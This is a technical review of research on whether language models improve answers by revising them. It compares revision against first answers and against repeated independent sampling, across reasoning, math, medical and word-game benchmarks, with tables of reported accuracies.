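By 2026 the models were much stronger, and researchers had begun to ask which tasks suit revision. Stav and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected revision to help, including satisfiability problems. In these, the model receives a list of clauses such as "x1 is true, or x15 is true, or x19 is false" and has to make each variable true or false so that every clause is satisfied. One example has 19 variables and 40 clauses, which gives more than half a million possible assignments, but checking one takes only 40 short steps.

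The table shows accuracy before and after revision, at temperature zero. A dagger marks a statistically significant gain. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions, here limited to multiple choice. The Gemini Pro column gives Gemini 3 Pro's results, except on that exam, where the researchers had to use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
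|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 34.6 → 65.0† | 75.6 → 93.6† | 78.6 → 92.7† | 60.7 → 82.9† | 97.0 → 100† |
| BBEH, short answers | 17.0 → 25.7† | 28.8 → 31.9† | 35.3 → 47.0† | 38.2 → 43.4† | 80.9 → 82.3† |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8† | 42.0 → 47.8† | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0† | 16.5 → 23.5† | 34.2 → 35.4 |

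The satisfiability results are the strongest in this literature. Claude Haiku corrected about 74 percent of its wrong assignments and made none of its right ones wrong. Even Mistral Large, which did the latter most often, made only 6 percent of its right assignments wrong.

The prompts explain part of the improvement. For satisfiability, the first prompt asks for an assignment, while the second sets out a procedure for checking each clause. A user could have requested that check from the start, and by Kamoi and colleagues' standard the first prompt should have included it. The prompts differ more on BBEH, where the first introduces the model as a "precise short-answer engine" or its multiple-choice equivalent and requires an answer in a fixed form, while the last says that the model may think step by step. Some of the gain on BBEH could therefore come from ordinary chain of thought, which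 the first prompt discouraged. The comparison is fairer on Humanity's Last Exam, where both prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning. All five models improved on it, two of them significantly. Stav and colleagues did not test whether a second independent attempt would have done as well.

One test of whether checkability explains the gains used ratings from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which scored each of BBEH's 23 tasks from 1 to 100 for how easily someone could verify an answer and for how much reasoning the task required. The average gain across models correlated with both checkability (Spearman's ρ = 0.65) and required reasoning (ρ = 0.54), but had almost no relation to starting accuracy (ρ = 0.05). Spearman's ρ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

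Individual tasks fit this pattern loosely. Film recommendation, near the bottom on both ratings, lost 4.3 points. The largest gain, 16.2 points, was on zebra puzzles, in which the solver combines clues to work out who owns what. The judges rated these puzzles highest for reasoning but only 36 for checkability. Letting a model think step by step also helps most on tasks like this, so the correlation with reasoning may partly reflect the unequal prompts. For Gemini 3 Pro alone, the correlation with checkability was 0.13 and not significant.

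Stav and colleagues also tried three word games, which often have no single right move. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to three target words and away from three decoys. Claude Haiku replaced 98.7 percent of its clues on review, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini Flash Lite replaced 85 percent and improved from 1.20 to 1.29, so frequent changes did not by themselves lower scores. In Wordle, Mistral Large's score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 even though it revised 0.0 percent of its guesses, so a difference of that size must come from something other than revision.

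### Twenty-nine open models

Zhang covered far more models on less specialised tasks. The study includes 29 models with downloadable weights, the largest with 123 billion parameters. Besides BoolQ and GSM8K, it uses Corr2Cause, whose questions ask whether a set of correlations supports a claim about cause and effect. Accepting every revision had mixed results:

| Task | Settings tested | Settings where revision lowered accuracy |
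|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 |

On BoolQ, 12 of the 20 losses were smaller than one point, but a few were large. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, and Devstral 2 from 91.4 to 30.5. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would give about 50 percent, so the scoring program probably couldn't read many of Devstral's revised answers. In the records Zhang could check, unreadable answers counted as wrong.

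The largest gains call for similar caution. Llama-3.1-8B's 25.5-point gain on GSM8K started from 17.4 percent, far below what the model can do. In *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, a discussion on the model's download page, the user tanliboy asked why a test of the same model had given 77 percent when Meta reported 84.5. A Meta employee confirmed the 84.5, pointed to the company's model card, and got 82 to 85 percent with the conversation format Meta had used in training. No prompt in that discussion produced a score near 17 percent.

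Most of the other models without reasoning training also start low in Zhang's data. Qwen2.5-72B gets 41 percent of these grade-school problems right and Gemma 3 27B gets 21 percent, whereas GPT-4 scored 95.5 percent in 2023. Zhang reports the settings for one model, OLMo-3-7B, which was given a raw prompt without the conversation format and a limit of 256 tokens per answer. If similar settings applied to Llama, many of its first answers may have been incomplete or in the wrong form, and part of the gain would come from fixing the output format instead of the reasoning. If Llama had started at 84.5 percent with the same recovery and harm rates, revision would have lowered its score by about 11 points. The rates would surely have been different, but the calculation shows how much the headline gain depends on the low starting score.

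On Corr2Cause, three models each scored 84.77 percent before revision, which is probably the score for answering "no" every time. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, one of the largest gains in the study, but was still below that score. The revision prompt for this task asked models to correct any answer that the premises did not justify, which may simply have made them answer "no" more often. Separate counts of "yes" and "no" answers would show whether this happened, but Zhang reports only how many answers were right or wrong.

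### Medical questions

The results are also mixed outside mathematics and logic. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model first reasoned step by step in the role of a physician. It then took the role of a critical reviewer and either accepted its answer or wrote new reasoning and a new answer, for up to ten rounds.

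| Question set | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exams) | 87.8% → 88.8% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
| HeadQA (Spanish specialist exams) | 91.4% → 90.6% | 79.1% → 79.1% |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 70.8% → 69.0% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

No change is larger than two points, and GPT-4o's loss on HeadQA amounts to two questions out of 244. Zhan and colleagues report no significance tests, so even the direction of the effects is uncertain. The reviewer role made it easy for GPT-4o to approve its own work, and it accepted its first answer on more than 85 percent of the questions in each set. This limited both the damage and the possible benefit of revision. Extra rounds did not help, and accuracy usually settled after a few, although GPT-4o-mini's score on MedQA kept moving up and down.

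Zhan and colleagues suggest that a reviewer can find more to correct in answers to exam questions that take several steps of reasoning, whereas errors on PubMedQA come from misreading the evidence, which a reviewer can do again. They didn't test this explanation, and the differences between the question sets are small enough to be due to chance.

### The wording of the request

A badly worded review request can make revision look worse than it is, just as the answer key and the first prompt can make it look better. Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. After one round, Llama-2 scored 43.5 percent on GSM8K with a prompt that said the answer "could be either correct or incorrect" and asked the model to look for serious problems, and 58.0 percent with "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." On CommonSenseQA the first prompt did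 better, scoring 37.5 percent against 24.0 for the second. None of the prompts raised either model's accuracy above that of its first answers.

Zhang ran a more controlled comparison on BoolQ, giving 11 models the same first answers to revise under five kinds of instruction:

- *Neutral* asked the model to double-check, and to change its answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it.
- *Stay* encouraged the model to keep its answer unless there was a direct contradiction.
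- *Hard stay* did the same more strongly.
- *Switch* encouraged the model to move away from its answer if the earlier reasoning had a plausible weakness.
- *Hard switch* pushed harder in that direction.

All five prompts lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Stronger instructions to switch increased both helpful and harmful changes, but the harmful ones grew faster. The drop under the two "stay" prompts is odd, since a model that always obeyed them would lose no accuracy. Zhang gives no measure of uncertainty for these averages, so the ranking of the milder prompts could be due to chance. The comparison also covers only one task, on which most models start above 80 percent accuracy and have few errors to fix.

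### Revising only some answers

*Are You Sure?* cites research that found students usually improve their exam scores by changing answers after careful thought. Those students choose which answers to revisit, whereas a standard two-pass experiment asks the model to reconsider every answer. If researchers could predict which answers revision would correct, they could ask the model to revise only those.

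Zhang tried to make this prediction with a small classifier, called a gate. Its inputs are features of the first response, such as the probabilities the model gave to its words, the length of the response and whether it contains a readable answer. From examples with known answers, the gate learns which features go with helpful and harmful revisions. It is then used to choose whether to run each revision, and skipping one saves computation.

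The gate worked well for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. Revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, but using the gate raised it to 86.0, because the revisions the gate allowed corrected 276 wrong answers and made 106 correct ones wrong. More often, the gate brought little benefit. Llama-3.1-8B reached 43.0 percent on GSM8K when it revised every answer and 43.6 with the gate. On Corr2Cause, the gate left Qwen3-Coder-30B at 56.1 percent, although revising every answer would have raised its accuracy to 83.7.

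On BoolQ, the gate beat both always revising and never revising in 19 of 25 cases. Its median gain over the first answers was half a point. It beat both policies in only 5 of 28 cases on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause.

Zhang also chose one of three policies for each combination of model and task: never revise, always revise, or use the gate. In 10 of the 82 combinations, the chosen policy did worse than keeping the first answers. Even these modest results may be too favourable, because Zhang could not confirm for every run that the data used to build and choose the gates was separate from the test data. The method also needs labelled examples for each task, which a user with a single question of an unfamiliar kind does not have.

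Revision may not improve an uncertain answer, since the model may lack a fact it needs. The gate that decides whether to revise therefore has to predict the effect of the revision, which is harder than predicting whether the first answer is wrong.

### What separates gains from losses

Being able to check an answer helps mainly by making a model less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. In the experiments of Stav and colleagues, revision spoiled 0 to 6 percent of the right answers to satisfiability problems, compared with 27 to 77 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. A model that properly checks a correct assignment will find that it satisfies every clause and have no reason to change it, whereas the correct choice on an expert question may look no better than the other options. As with the small Sudoku puzzles, though, revision can still do harm when a task is checkable in principle.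 GPT-4's score fell 6.5 points over two rounds of revision on GSM8K, where anyone can redo the arithmetic.

Starting accuracy matters as the identity predicts. Claude Haiku spoiled 77 percent of its right answers on Humanity's Last Exam and still gained 2.5 points. Most of Zhang's 28 BoolQ settings ended in a loss, and the model started above 80 percent in 27 of them. But a model that starts high can still gain. Gemini 3 Pro went from 97 to 100 percent on satisfiability without spoiling an answer.

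The wording of the request matters most when it implies that the answer is wrong. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell 37.7 points after one request to "find problems", and a user's reply of "I don't think so" caused nearly three times the loss that "Are you sure?" did. A balanced request is safer but can still lower accuracy. Llama-2 lost 26.5 points on CommonSenseQA with a prompt that allowed for the answer being right or wrong.

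Stronger models seem to do less damage when they revise their answers. Huang and colleagues tested Llama-2 and GPT-4-Turbo with identical prompts on GSM8K. Llama-2 lost so much accuracy in its first round of revision that it must have changed at least 30 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. For GPT-4-Turbo, that share was at most about 13 percent, even if it corrected all its errors. Gemini Pro, the strongest model that Stav and colleagues tested, improved on all seven of their tasks.

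It is harder to say how much of the contrast between 2023 and 2026 comes from better models, because the tasks and prompts also changed. Huang and colleagues took question sets from papers that had relied on the answer key, and Stav and colleagues picked tasks that seemed to favour revision. Zhang's data covers older and newer models on the same questions but shows no steady trend. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B lost 8.5 points and the newer, smaller Qwen3-4B lost 0.1, but on GSM8K the older model lost 0.8 points and the newer one 6.3.

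## Separating finding an error from fixing it

A low recovery rate doesn't show why revision failed. The model may have missed the mistake when rereading its answer, or detected it but been unable to produce anything better. In the egg problem, a model that confirms 77 has missed the slip in 4 × 24, while one that rejects 86, multiplies again and gets 94 has found the slip without fixing it. A two-pass experiment counts these failures alike because both final answers are wrong. A better checker would help the first model, but the second needs to multiply more accurately. Tsui describes a similar ambiguity, in which a model that leaves an error alone may lack the knowledge to correct it or may not use the knowledge it has.

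Researchers can separate the two abilities by testing one at a time. To test finding, they ask a model whether or where a solution goes wrong and check its answer. To test fixing, they tell the model this information and count how many errors it repairs. Ordinary two-pass results also give some evidence about finding, because a model that recognises its errors should change wrong answers more often than right ones.

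### Locating the first wrong step

The view that models fail to find mistakes comes largely from *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023). Its dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 reasoning traces that Google's PaLM 2 generated on five tasks. For four tasks, at least three non-experts marked the first wrong step in each trace, and they agreed almost perfectly. For the fifth, which is about matching brackets, a program did most of the marking.

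The researchers then asked five models for the number of the first wrong step, or for a statement that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9 percent correct when it judged one step at a time and 39.8 percent when it judged the whole trace at once. PaLM 2 reached 24.7 percent at most. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step before judging it, it located 90.7 percent of mistakes in puzzles about swapped objects but 10.3 percent in logical deduction. Judging steps separately produced more false alarms on traces without a mistake, probably because every judgement is another chance to raise one.

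To test whether PaLM 2 could fix errors, Tyen and colleagues cut each trace off just before the first wrong step. The model rewrote that step at temperature one, with up to eight tries to produce a different one, and finished the trace at temperature zero. For comparison, they also restarted traces from a random step.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true location | Right answers lost, random location |
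|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Using the true location of the error multiplied the number of repairs by between 1.7 and 3.5, and Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck in self-correction. Their title makes a stronger claim than their results support, because 56 to 82 percent of the wrong answers stayed wrong even with the true location. The procedure also makes fixing easier than it would be in practice. A program removes the bad step, so PaLM 2 doesn't have to identify what was wrong with it and only has to try again from the correct steps before it.

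A trace can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, in which case restarting it can only make the answer worse. In one example, PaLM 2 left "hypochlorite" out of an intermediate list but included it in the final list, which was correctly sorted. On the swapped-objects task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that backtracking would raise the accuracy of a model that starts at 50 percent to 68.6 percent, but lower that of a model that starts at 99 percent to 92.8 percent.

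Locating errors is still difficult for more recent models. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset and found that Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, located about 52 percent of the mistakes. This is close to GPT-4's best overall score, but that score also counts traces without a mistake, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests models on records of AI agents using tools, Gemini 3 Flash judged 81.6 percent of individual steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8 percent of cases. The researchers suggest that one early mistake makes many later steps wrong, and that these later errors are easier to recognise than the original mistake.

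### Keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides revision differently, into confidence, the share of right answers a model keeps (one minus the harm rate), and critique, the share of wrong answers it fixes (the recovery rate). Across eleven models and six datasets, the models generally kept most of their right answers and fixed few of their wrong ones. Models with similar starting accuracy could still revise very differently. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B kept 99.9 percent of its right answers and fixed 7.5 percent of its wrong ones, while Llama-3-70B kept 97.3 percent and fixed 48.1 percent.

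The researchers then tried to change this behaviour in Llama-3-8B by rewording the request. The table gives averages over GSM8K, BoolQ and MMLU (a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions).

| Request | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The question again | 90.9% | 29.3% |
| A remark that the answer is probably correct | 96.2% | 14.6% |
| "Are you sure?" and a request to reconsider | 67.8% | 48.7% |

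Each wording improved one rate and worsened the other. The wordings made the model more or less likely to change its answers, but there is little sign that they made it better at choosing which ones to change.

BoolQ gives the clearest view of error detection because its questions are yes-or-no, so a model that recognises its answer is wrong also knows the correct one. Llama-3-8B changed 29.8 percent of its wrong answers and 14.0 percent of its right ones when the question was repeated, and 62.3 and 45.4 percent when it was asked "Are you sure?" It changed wrong answers more often than right ones in both cases, so it had some signal about its errors, but a weak one.

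On other tasks, the critique score measures finding and fixing errors together. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that when a wrong answer stays wrong, they cannot tell whether the model tends to stick with its answers or the question was too hard for it.

### Asking for a verdict and a repair separately

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, used separate prompts to measure how well models find errors and how well they fix them. Three older models attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. For each wrong solution, Li asked the model in one prompt whether the solution was correct, and in another to check and correct it. Li also tested whether it helped to give the model its own guess about where the error was.

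| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Corrected | Corrected with the model's own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

Claude corrected almost three times as many wrong solutions as it identified. A model can reach the right answer by working through a problem again, without first recognising that the earlier answer was wrong.

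Li's experiment can't establish that GPT-3.5 detects errors well but fixes them poorly, though it seems to, because Li reports verdicts only for wrong solutions. A model that called every solution wrong would score 100 percent. A fair measure of detection also needs the share of correct solutions that the model rejects.

The hints roughly halved corrections by GPT-3.5 and Claude, perhaps because they often pointed to the wrong step. Li states in the abstract that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek went from five corrections to eight. With only 30 errors, that difference could be due to chance. Li also claims that stronger models make "deeper" errors, based on DeepSeek's lower rate of correction without hints, but that too could be due to chance.

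### People and models under the same rules

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* adds a human comparison. People and models first answered a question, then saw it again together with an earlier answer and decided whether to keep or revise it. They received no other information. The earlier answer could be their own, that of another person or model of the same kind, or one that crossed from people to models or the reverse. The human annotators were 10 to 15 non-experts in India for each dataset, with four or five usually answering each item. They worked on three tasks:

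- On 908 film reviews, they had to guess the score from 1 to 10 that the reviewer had given.
- On 709 items from MalAlgoQA, a mathematics dataset, they saw a question with a selected answer, which could be wrong, and chose which of four explanations led to it. This is closer to matching an argument to its conclusion than to solving a problem.
- On 250 items from TISER, they answered questions about the order of events in their own words, and a language model graded the answers.

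The table shows results before and after revision, as mean squared error for film ratings (lower is better) and accuracy for the other tasks.

| | Film ratings (error) | MalAlgoQA | TISER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
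| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
| Majority vote of models | 1.718 → 1.844 | 85.1% → 88.9% | 51.6% → 53.6% |
| People, average | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |
| People, top three | 1.602 → 1.205 | 90.1% → 92.0% | 49.0% → 51.3% |
| Majority vote of people | 1.750 → 1.510 | 90.3% → 97.6% | 44.8% → 58.0% |

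People improved on average on all three tasks, which no model did. Every model got worse at film ratings. People had more room to improve there, since their first guesses were worse on average than any model's, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. The three best annotators started level with Claude and reduced their error by a quarter, while Claude's rose by 29 percent.

The human gains may still be somewhat inflated. The second pass collected about twice as many human answers per item as the first, because it included people revising one another's work as well as their own. More votes make a majority more reliable, and another person's answer brings new information.

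The researchers also had each model answer again without seeing its first answer, in ten runs. On MalAlgoQA, revising and starting over gave statistically indistinguishable results for four models, while Claude did two points worse when revising. On film ratings, all five models did significantly worse when revising than when starting over.

The source of the earlier answer didn't explain the failures. On balance, people improved, or at least did not worsen, nearly all the answers they received, including models' film ratings that were better than the people's own. Models mostly made each other's film ratings worse. They improved the human ratings, but these had larger errors to begin with, so moving them towards a model's usual guess was often enough to reduce the error.

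### Why noticing errors didn't raise accuracy

On MalAlgoQA, the models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. They could evidently detect some of their errors, but their accuracy barely changed. On film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6, so they could barely detect which of their guesses were inaccurate.

When most answers are right, a model can revise wrong answers at three or four times the rate of right ones and still not improve its accuracy. Suppose a model has 80 right answers out of 100 and revises 20 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones, which is four of each. On multiple-choice questions, all four revised right answers become wrong, so accuracy stays level only if all four revised wrong answers become right. If only a third of revised wrong answers become right, the model would need to revise wrong answers at twelve times the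 rate of right ones to break even. Flat accuracy could therefore come from weak detection, poor repair or both.

An oracle condition helps separate these explanations. The researchers told each model whether its MalAlgoQA answer was correct, without revealing the right choice, and let it answer again. A model that ruled out its rejected answer and guessed among the other three would fix 33.3 percent of its errors on average. The counts below follow from the reported rates.

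| Model | Initially wrong, of 709 | Errors fixed | Number fixed | Expected from guessing | Gain over unaided revision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 159 | 16.8% | 27 | 53 | 5.9 |
| Mistral Large | 177 | 17.1% | 30 | 59 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 33.4% | 47 | 47 | 7.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 121 | 37.2% | 45 | 40 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 41.3% | 15 | 12 | 1.1 |

Llama and Mistral fixed only about half as many errors as guessing would have. The researchers conclude that the strongest models do have a real ability to correct errors. But Claude beat guessing by about five answers and DeepSeek-R1 by about three. The sample is small, even though the results are averaged over ten runs of the same questions.

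A model can do worse than guessing if it repeats the rejected answer. A model that did so half the time and otherwise guessed would fix 16.7 percent of its errors, almost exactly the rate for Llama and Mistral. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2025) reports similar behaviour on other multiple-choice tests, where models often stayed with one or two options even after being told several times that they were wrong.

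The researchers tested two newer models on MalAlgoQA with ordinary revision only. Over five runs, accuracy fell from 96.78 to 96.36 percent for GPT-5-mini and from 84.21 to 83.14 percent for GPT-5.2. They describe these decreases as consistent, but GPT-5-mini's drop amounts to three questions and is smaller than the variation between its second-pass runs. They report neither revision rates nor an oracle condition for these models, so the results don't show whether the models were limited by finding errors or by fixing them.

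The experiment's prompt may have encouraged the models to change their answers. It presented the earlier answer as another annotator's, even when it was the model's own, and asked the model to agree or disagree. When the researchers repeated the film-rating task with a neutral prompt that allowed a revision only after the model had identified a specific error, the models revised far less and the harm shrank, though it did not disappear. The revision rates measured throughout the experiment therefore depend partly on the prompt, which limits what they can show about self-revision. Attributing the answer to someone else may also matter, since models correct the same mistake more readily when it appears in someone else's turn.

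### When the model knows more than that it is wrong

Telling a model only that its answer is wrong is a hard test of whether it can fix the error, because the model gets no hint about what to change. Jiang and colleagues gave models much more help. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini used the correct answer, and a full solution where one existed, to write feedback on what had gone wrong without revealing the answer. The model being tested could try up to ten times.

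Models improved far more with such detailed feedback than when they were told only that their answer was wrong. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3 percent accuracy with detailed feedback, 26.7 points higher than without the detail. But the models still levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback correctly, and on AIME even the best ones stayed 15 to 25 percent short of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, the strongest model tested, most of the remaining errors came from failing to use clear and accurate feedback, and fewer came from faults in the feedback.

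*MMErroR* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that work with images and text. On 200 examples, showing a model a faulty chain of reasoning barely improved its answers, marking the wrong step helped modestly, and naming the type of error helped most. Naming the type also reveals part of the fix, so a larger gain is expected. Still, the results suggest that locating an error isn't always enough for a model to fix it.

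### Whether detection is the bottleneck

Detection is not the general bottleneck that Tyen and colleagues' conclusion suggested, because telling models about their errors did not remove most of them. Their procedure left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected on every task, and on MalAlgoQA between 59 and 83 percent of errors remained even with perfectly accurate verdicts on which answers were wrong.

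Poor error detection explains why revision spoils correct answers better than it explains why revision fails to fix wrong ones. Models that were told their MalAlgoQA answer was right kept it 97 to 99.9 percent of the time, which removed nearly all the harm. Llama and Mistral had more trouble fixing errors than finding them, since they corrected few even when told their answers were wrong. GPT-4o gained 7.4 points from being told whether its answers were right, although it fixed errors no more often than random guessing would, so much of its trouble was not knowing which answers to keep.

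How much finding an error helps with fixing it also depends on how many possible answers a task has. A model that knows its answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong can switch to the other answer, but on a competition problem it still has to solve the problem.

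## Does a second look beat a fresh attempt at the same cost?

Two-pass experiments compare a revised answer with the first one, but the revised answer takes more tokens because the model has to write a critique and a new solution. It could have used those extra tokens to solve the problem again from scratch. Someone with a fixed token budget needs to know whether revision improves accuracy more than further independent attempts would.

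The simplest way to use independent attempts is self-consistency. The model answers the same question several times at a temperature above zero, without seeing its other attempts, and a program returns the most common answer. If five attempts at the egg problem give 87, 77, 87, 96 and 87, the program returns 87.

Suppose each attempt is right 70 percent of the time and, in the worst case, all wrong attempts give the same answer. A vote among three attempts is then right 78.4 percent of the time, and a vote among five 83.7 percent. The vote is right more often if the wrong attempts give different answers. But if each attempt is right only 40 percent of the time and the wrong attempts give the same answer, a vote among three is right 35.2 percent of the time, so voting makes the model's usual mistake more likely.

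### Measuring accuracy against cost

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared seven prompting methods at equal budgets, mainly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The budgets went up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question, counting both the tokens the model read and those it wrote. Self-consistency usually matched or beat the more elaborate methods. Reflexion did worse than both self-consistency and a debate between copies of the model. In a test with GPT-4, Reflexion beat self-consistency by a wide margin only when an oracle told it which answers were right.

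GPT-4's own verdicts were a poor substitute for the oracle. When Wang and colleagues asked it whether its GSM8K answers were correct, it accepted 99.2 percent of the right ones but rejected only 15.6 percent of the wrong ones. On HotpotQA it rejected only 2.9 percent of the wrong ones. A procedure that retries only when such a judge rejects an answer will seldom retry. The study used 100 questions per dataset and gave no confidence intervals, so some of its smaller differences may be noise.

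Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, repeated the comparison with significance tests and a closer match of costs. The procedure has five steps, shown here with Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K:

1. For each question, the model writes 16 independent chains of thought at temperature 0.7.
2. A program draws N of the 16 at random, takes the most common answer, and records whether it is right and how many tokens those N chains used. It repeats this 200 times for each of eight values of N between 1 and 16.
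3. The averages form a curve of accuracy against cost. It starts at 70.1 percent for one attempt, which takes 297 tokens, and reaches 80.9 percent for sixteen attempts, which take 4,749.
4. The revision method answers the same questions, and the program counts every token the model writes, including critiques. Self-Refine with three rounds takes seven calls to the model and 1,784 tokens, and gets 72.0 percent right.
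5. A straight line between the two nearest points on the curve gives the accuracy of self-consistency at that cost. For 1,784 tokens, enough for about six attempts, it is 78.3 percent, so Self-Refine is 6.3 points behind.

Self-Refine would have appeared to gain 1.9 points over the single sampled attempt. The straight line in the last step slightly favours the revision method because the true curve lies above it.

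### Results at equal cost

Mirzaei compared seven methods with self-consistency on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and four of them on the 7-billion version, using 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. With the same amount of compute, no method was reliably better than self-consistency in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably worse.

All ten involved methods in which the model inspects its own output. The table gives each method's difference from self-consistency in percentage points and marks significant differences with a dagger. In forced Reflexion, a variant that Mirzaei devised, the model always reflects and retries three times. In best-of-eight, it writes eight solutions and picks the one it thinks best.

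| Model and test | Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion | Best-of-eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 | −5.0 | −7.7† |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −9.0† | −8.1† |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7† | −5.3† | −4.9 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −14.1† |
| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6† | −5.5† | −2.6 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −6.3† | −10.1† | −2.4 |

All 18 differences are negative, and this pattern is stronger evidence than any one of them. Only two of the ten results marked with a dagger remain significant under a stricter correction for running 36 tests, and Mirzaei chose this grouping of methods after seeing some of the results.

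Self-Refine lost to self-consistency mostly because it left accuracy unchanged. In five of the six settings, it was exactly as accurate as a single chain of thought at temperature zero, but used about five to six times as many tokens. Self-consistency improved accuracy with the same number of tokens.

Best-of-eight allows an even cleaner test, because a program can count votes among the same eight solutions that the model judged. Choosing the most common answer beat the model's choice by 8.0 and 11.3 points at 1.5B parameters, and by 5.3 and 17.3 points at 3B. At 7B the gaps were 2.0 and 1.3 points and no longer significant.

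The larger model was still no better than the majority vote at picking answers, though. It disagreed with the majority on only 8 of the 150 GSM8K questions and 24 of the MATH-500 questions. In the disagreements where one side was right, the model was right 20 percent of the time on GSM8K and 33 percent on MATH-500. These counts are small, but they give no sign that the model was close to outperforming the vote.

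The published version of Reflexion, in which the model decides whether to retry, looked better, but the 1.5B model never retried because it judged its first answer correct on all 300 questions. Reflection therefore contributed nothing to its GSM8K score, which was 3.9 points above the curve, a difference well within chance. The 3B model, running the same code, retried on 23 percent of GSM8K questions and 69 percent of MATH-500 questions, so the two models were effectively using different methods.

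These results cover only mathematics and small models that weren't trained to reason at length. A limit of 1,024 tokens per call also affected the scores. Long MATH-500 solutions hit the limit before reaching an answer, which makes a single attempt fail the question but removes only one ballot from a vote. When Mirzaei kept only the 109 MATH-500 questions for which every method had given a readable answer at 7B, best-of-eight scored 2.7 points higher than self-consistency, and Self-Refine's deficit shrank to 4.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. That subset leaves out the longer and harder questions, so it isn't obviously a fairer test.

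However, Mirzaei counted only the tokens a model writes, which favoured revision because a model that revises must also reread its earlier work. Independent attempts can also run at the same time, while each round of revision must wait for the previous one.

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for self-refinement in other model families. Llama 3.2 3B gained almost nothing, and the strongest models had little room to improve on GSM8K. Models of intermediate strength gained, but not much for the number of extra tokens they used.

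### Where large gains come from

Some studies report far larger gains from a second pass than any in Mirzaei's data. Butler, Kozodoi and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that one round of reflection raised the accuracy of Amazon's Nova Micro from 22 to 71 percent on 100 problems from MATH-500. They did not compare this with repeated sampling.

An ordinary chain of thought in the first pass might have produced most of the gain, without any error correction. The first prompt asked only for the answer, while the reflection prompt told the model to reiterate its answer "by thinking step by step". Amazon (2025) reports that Nova Micro scores 69.3 percent on the full MATH benchmark, close to its score after reflection. On a database task where the first prompt already asked for reasoning, most of the models that Butler and colleagues tested gained little or got worse.

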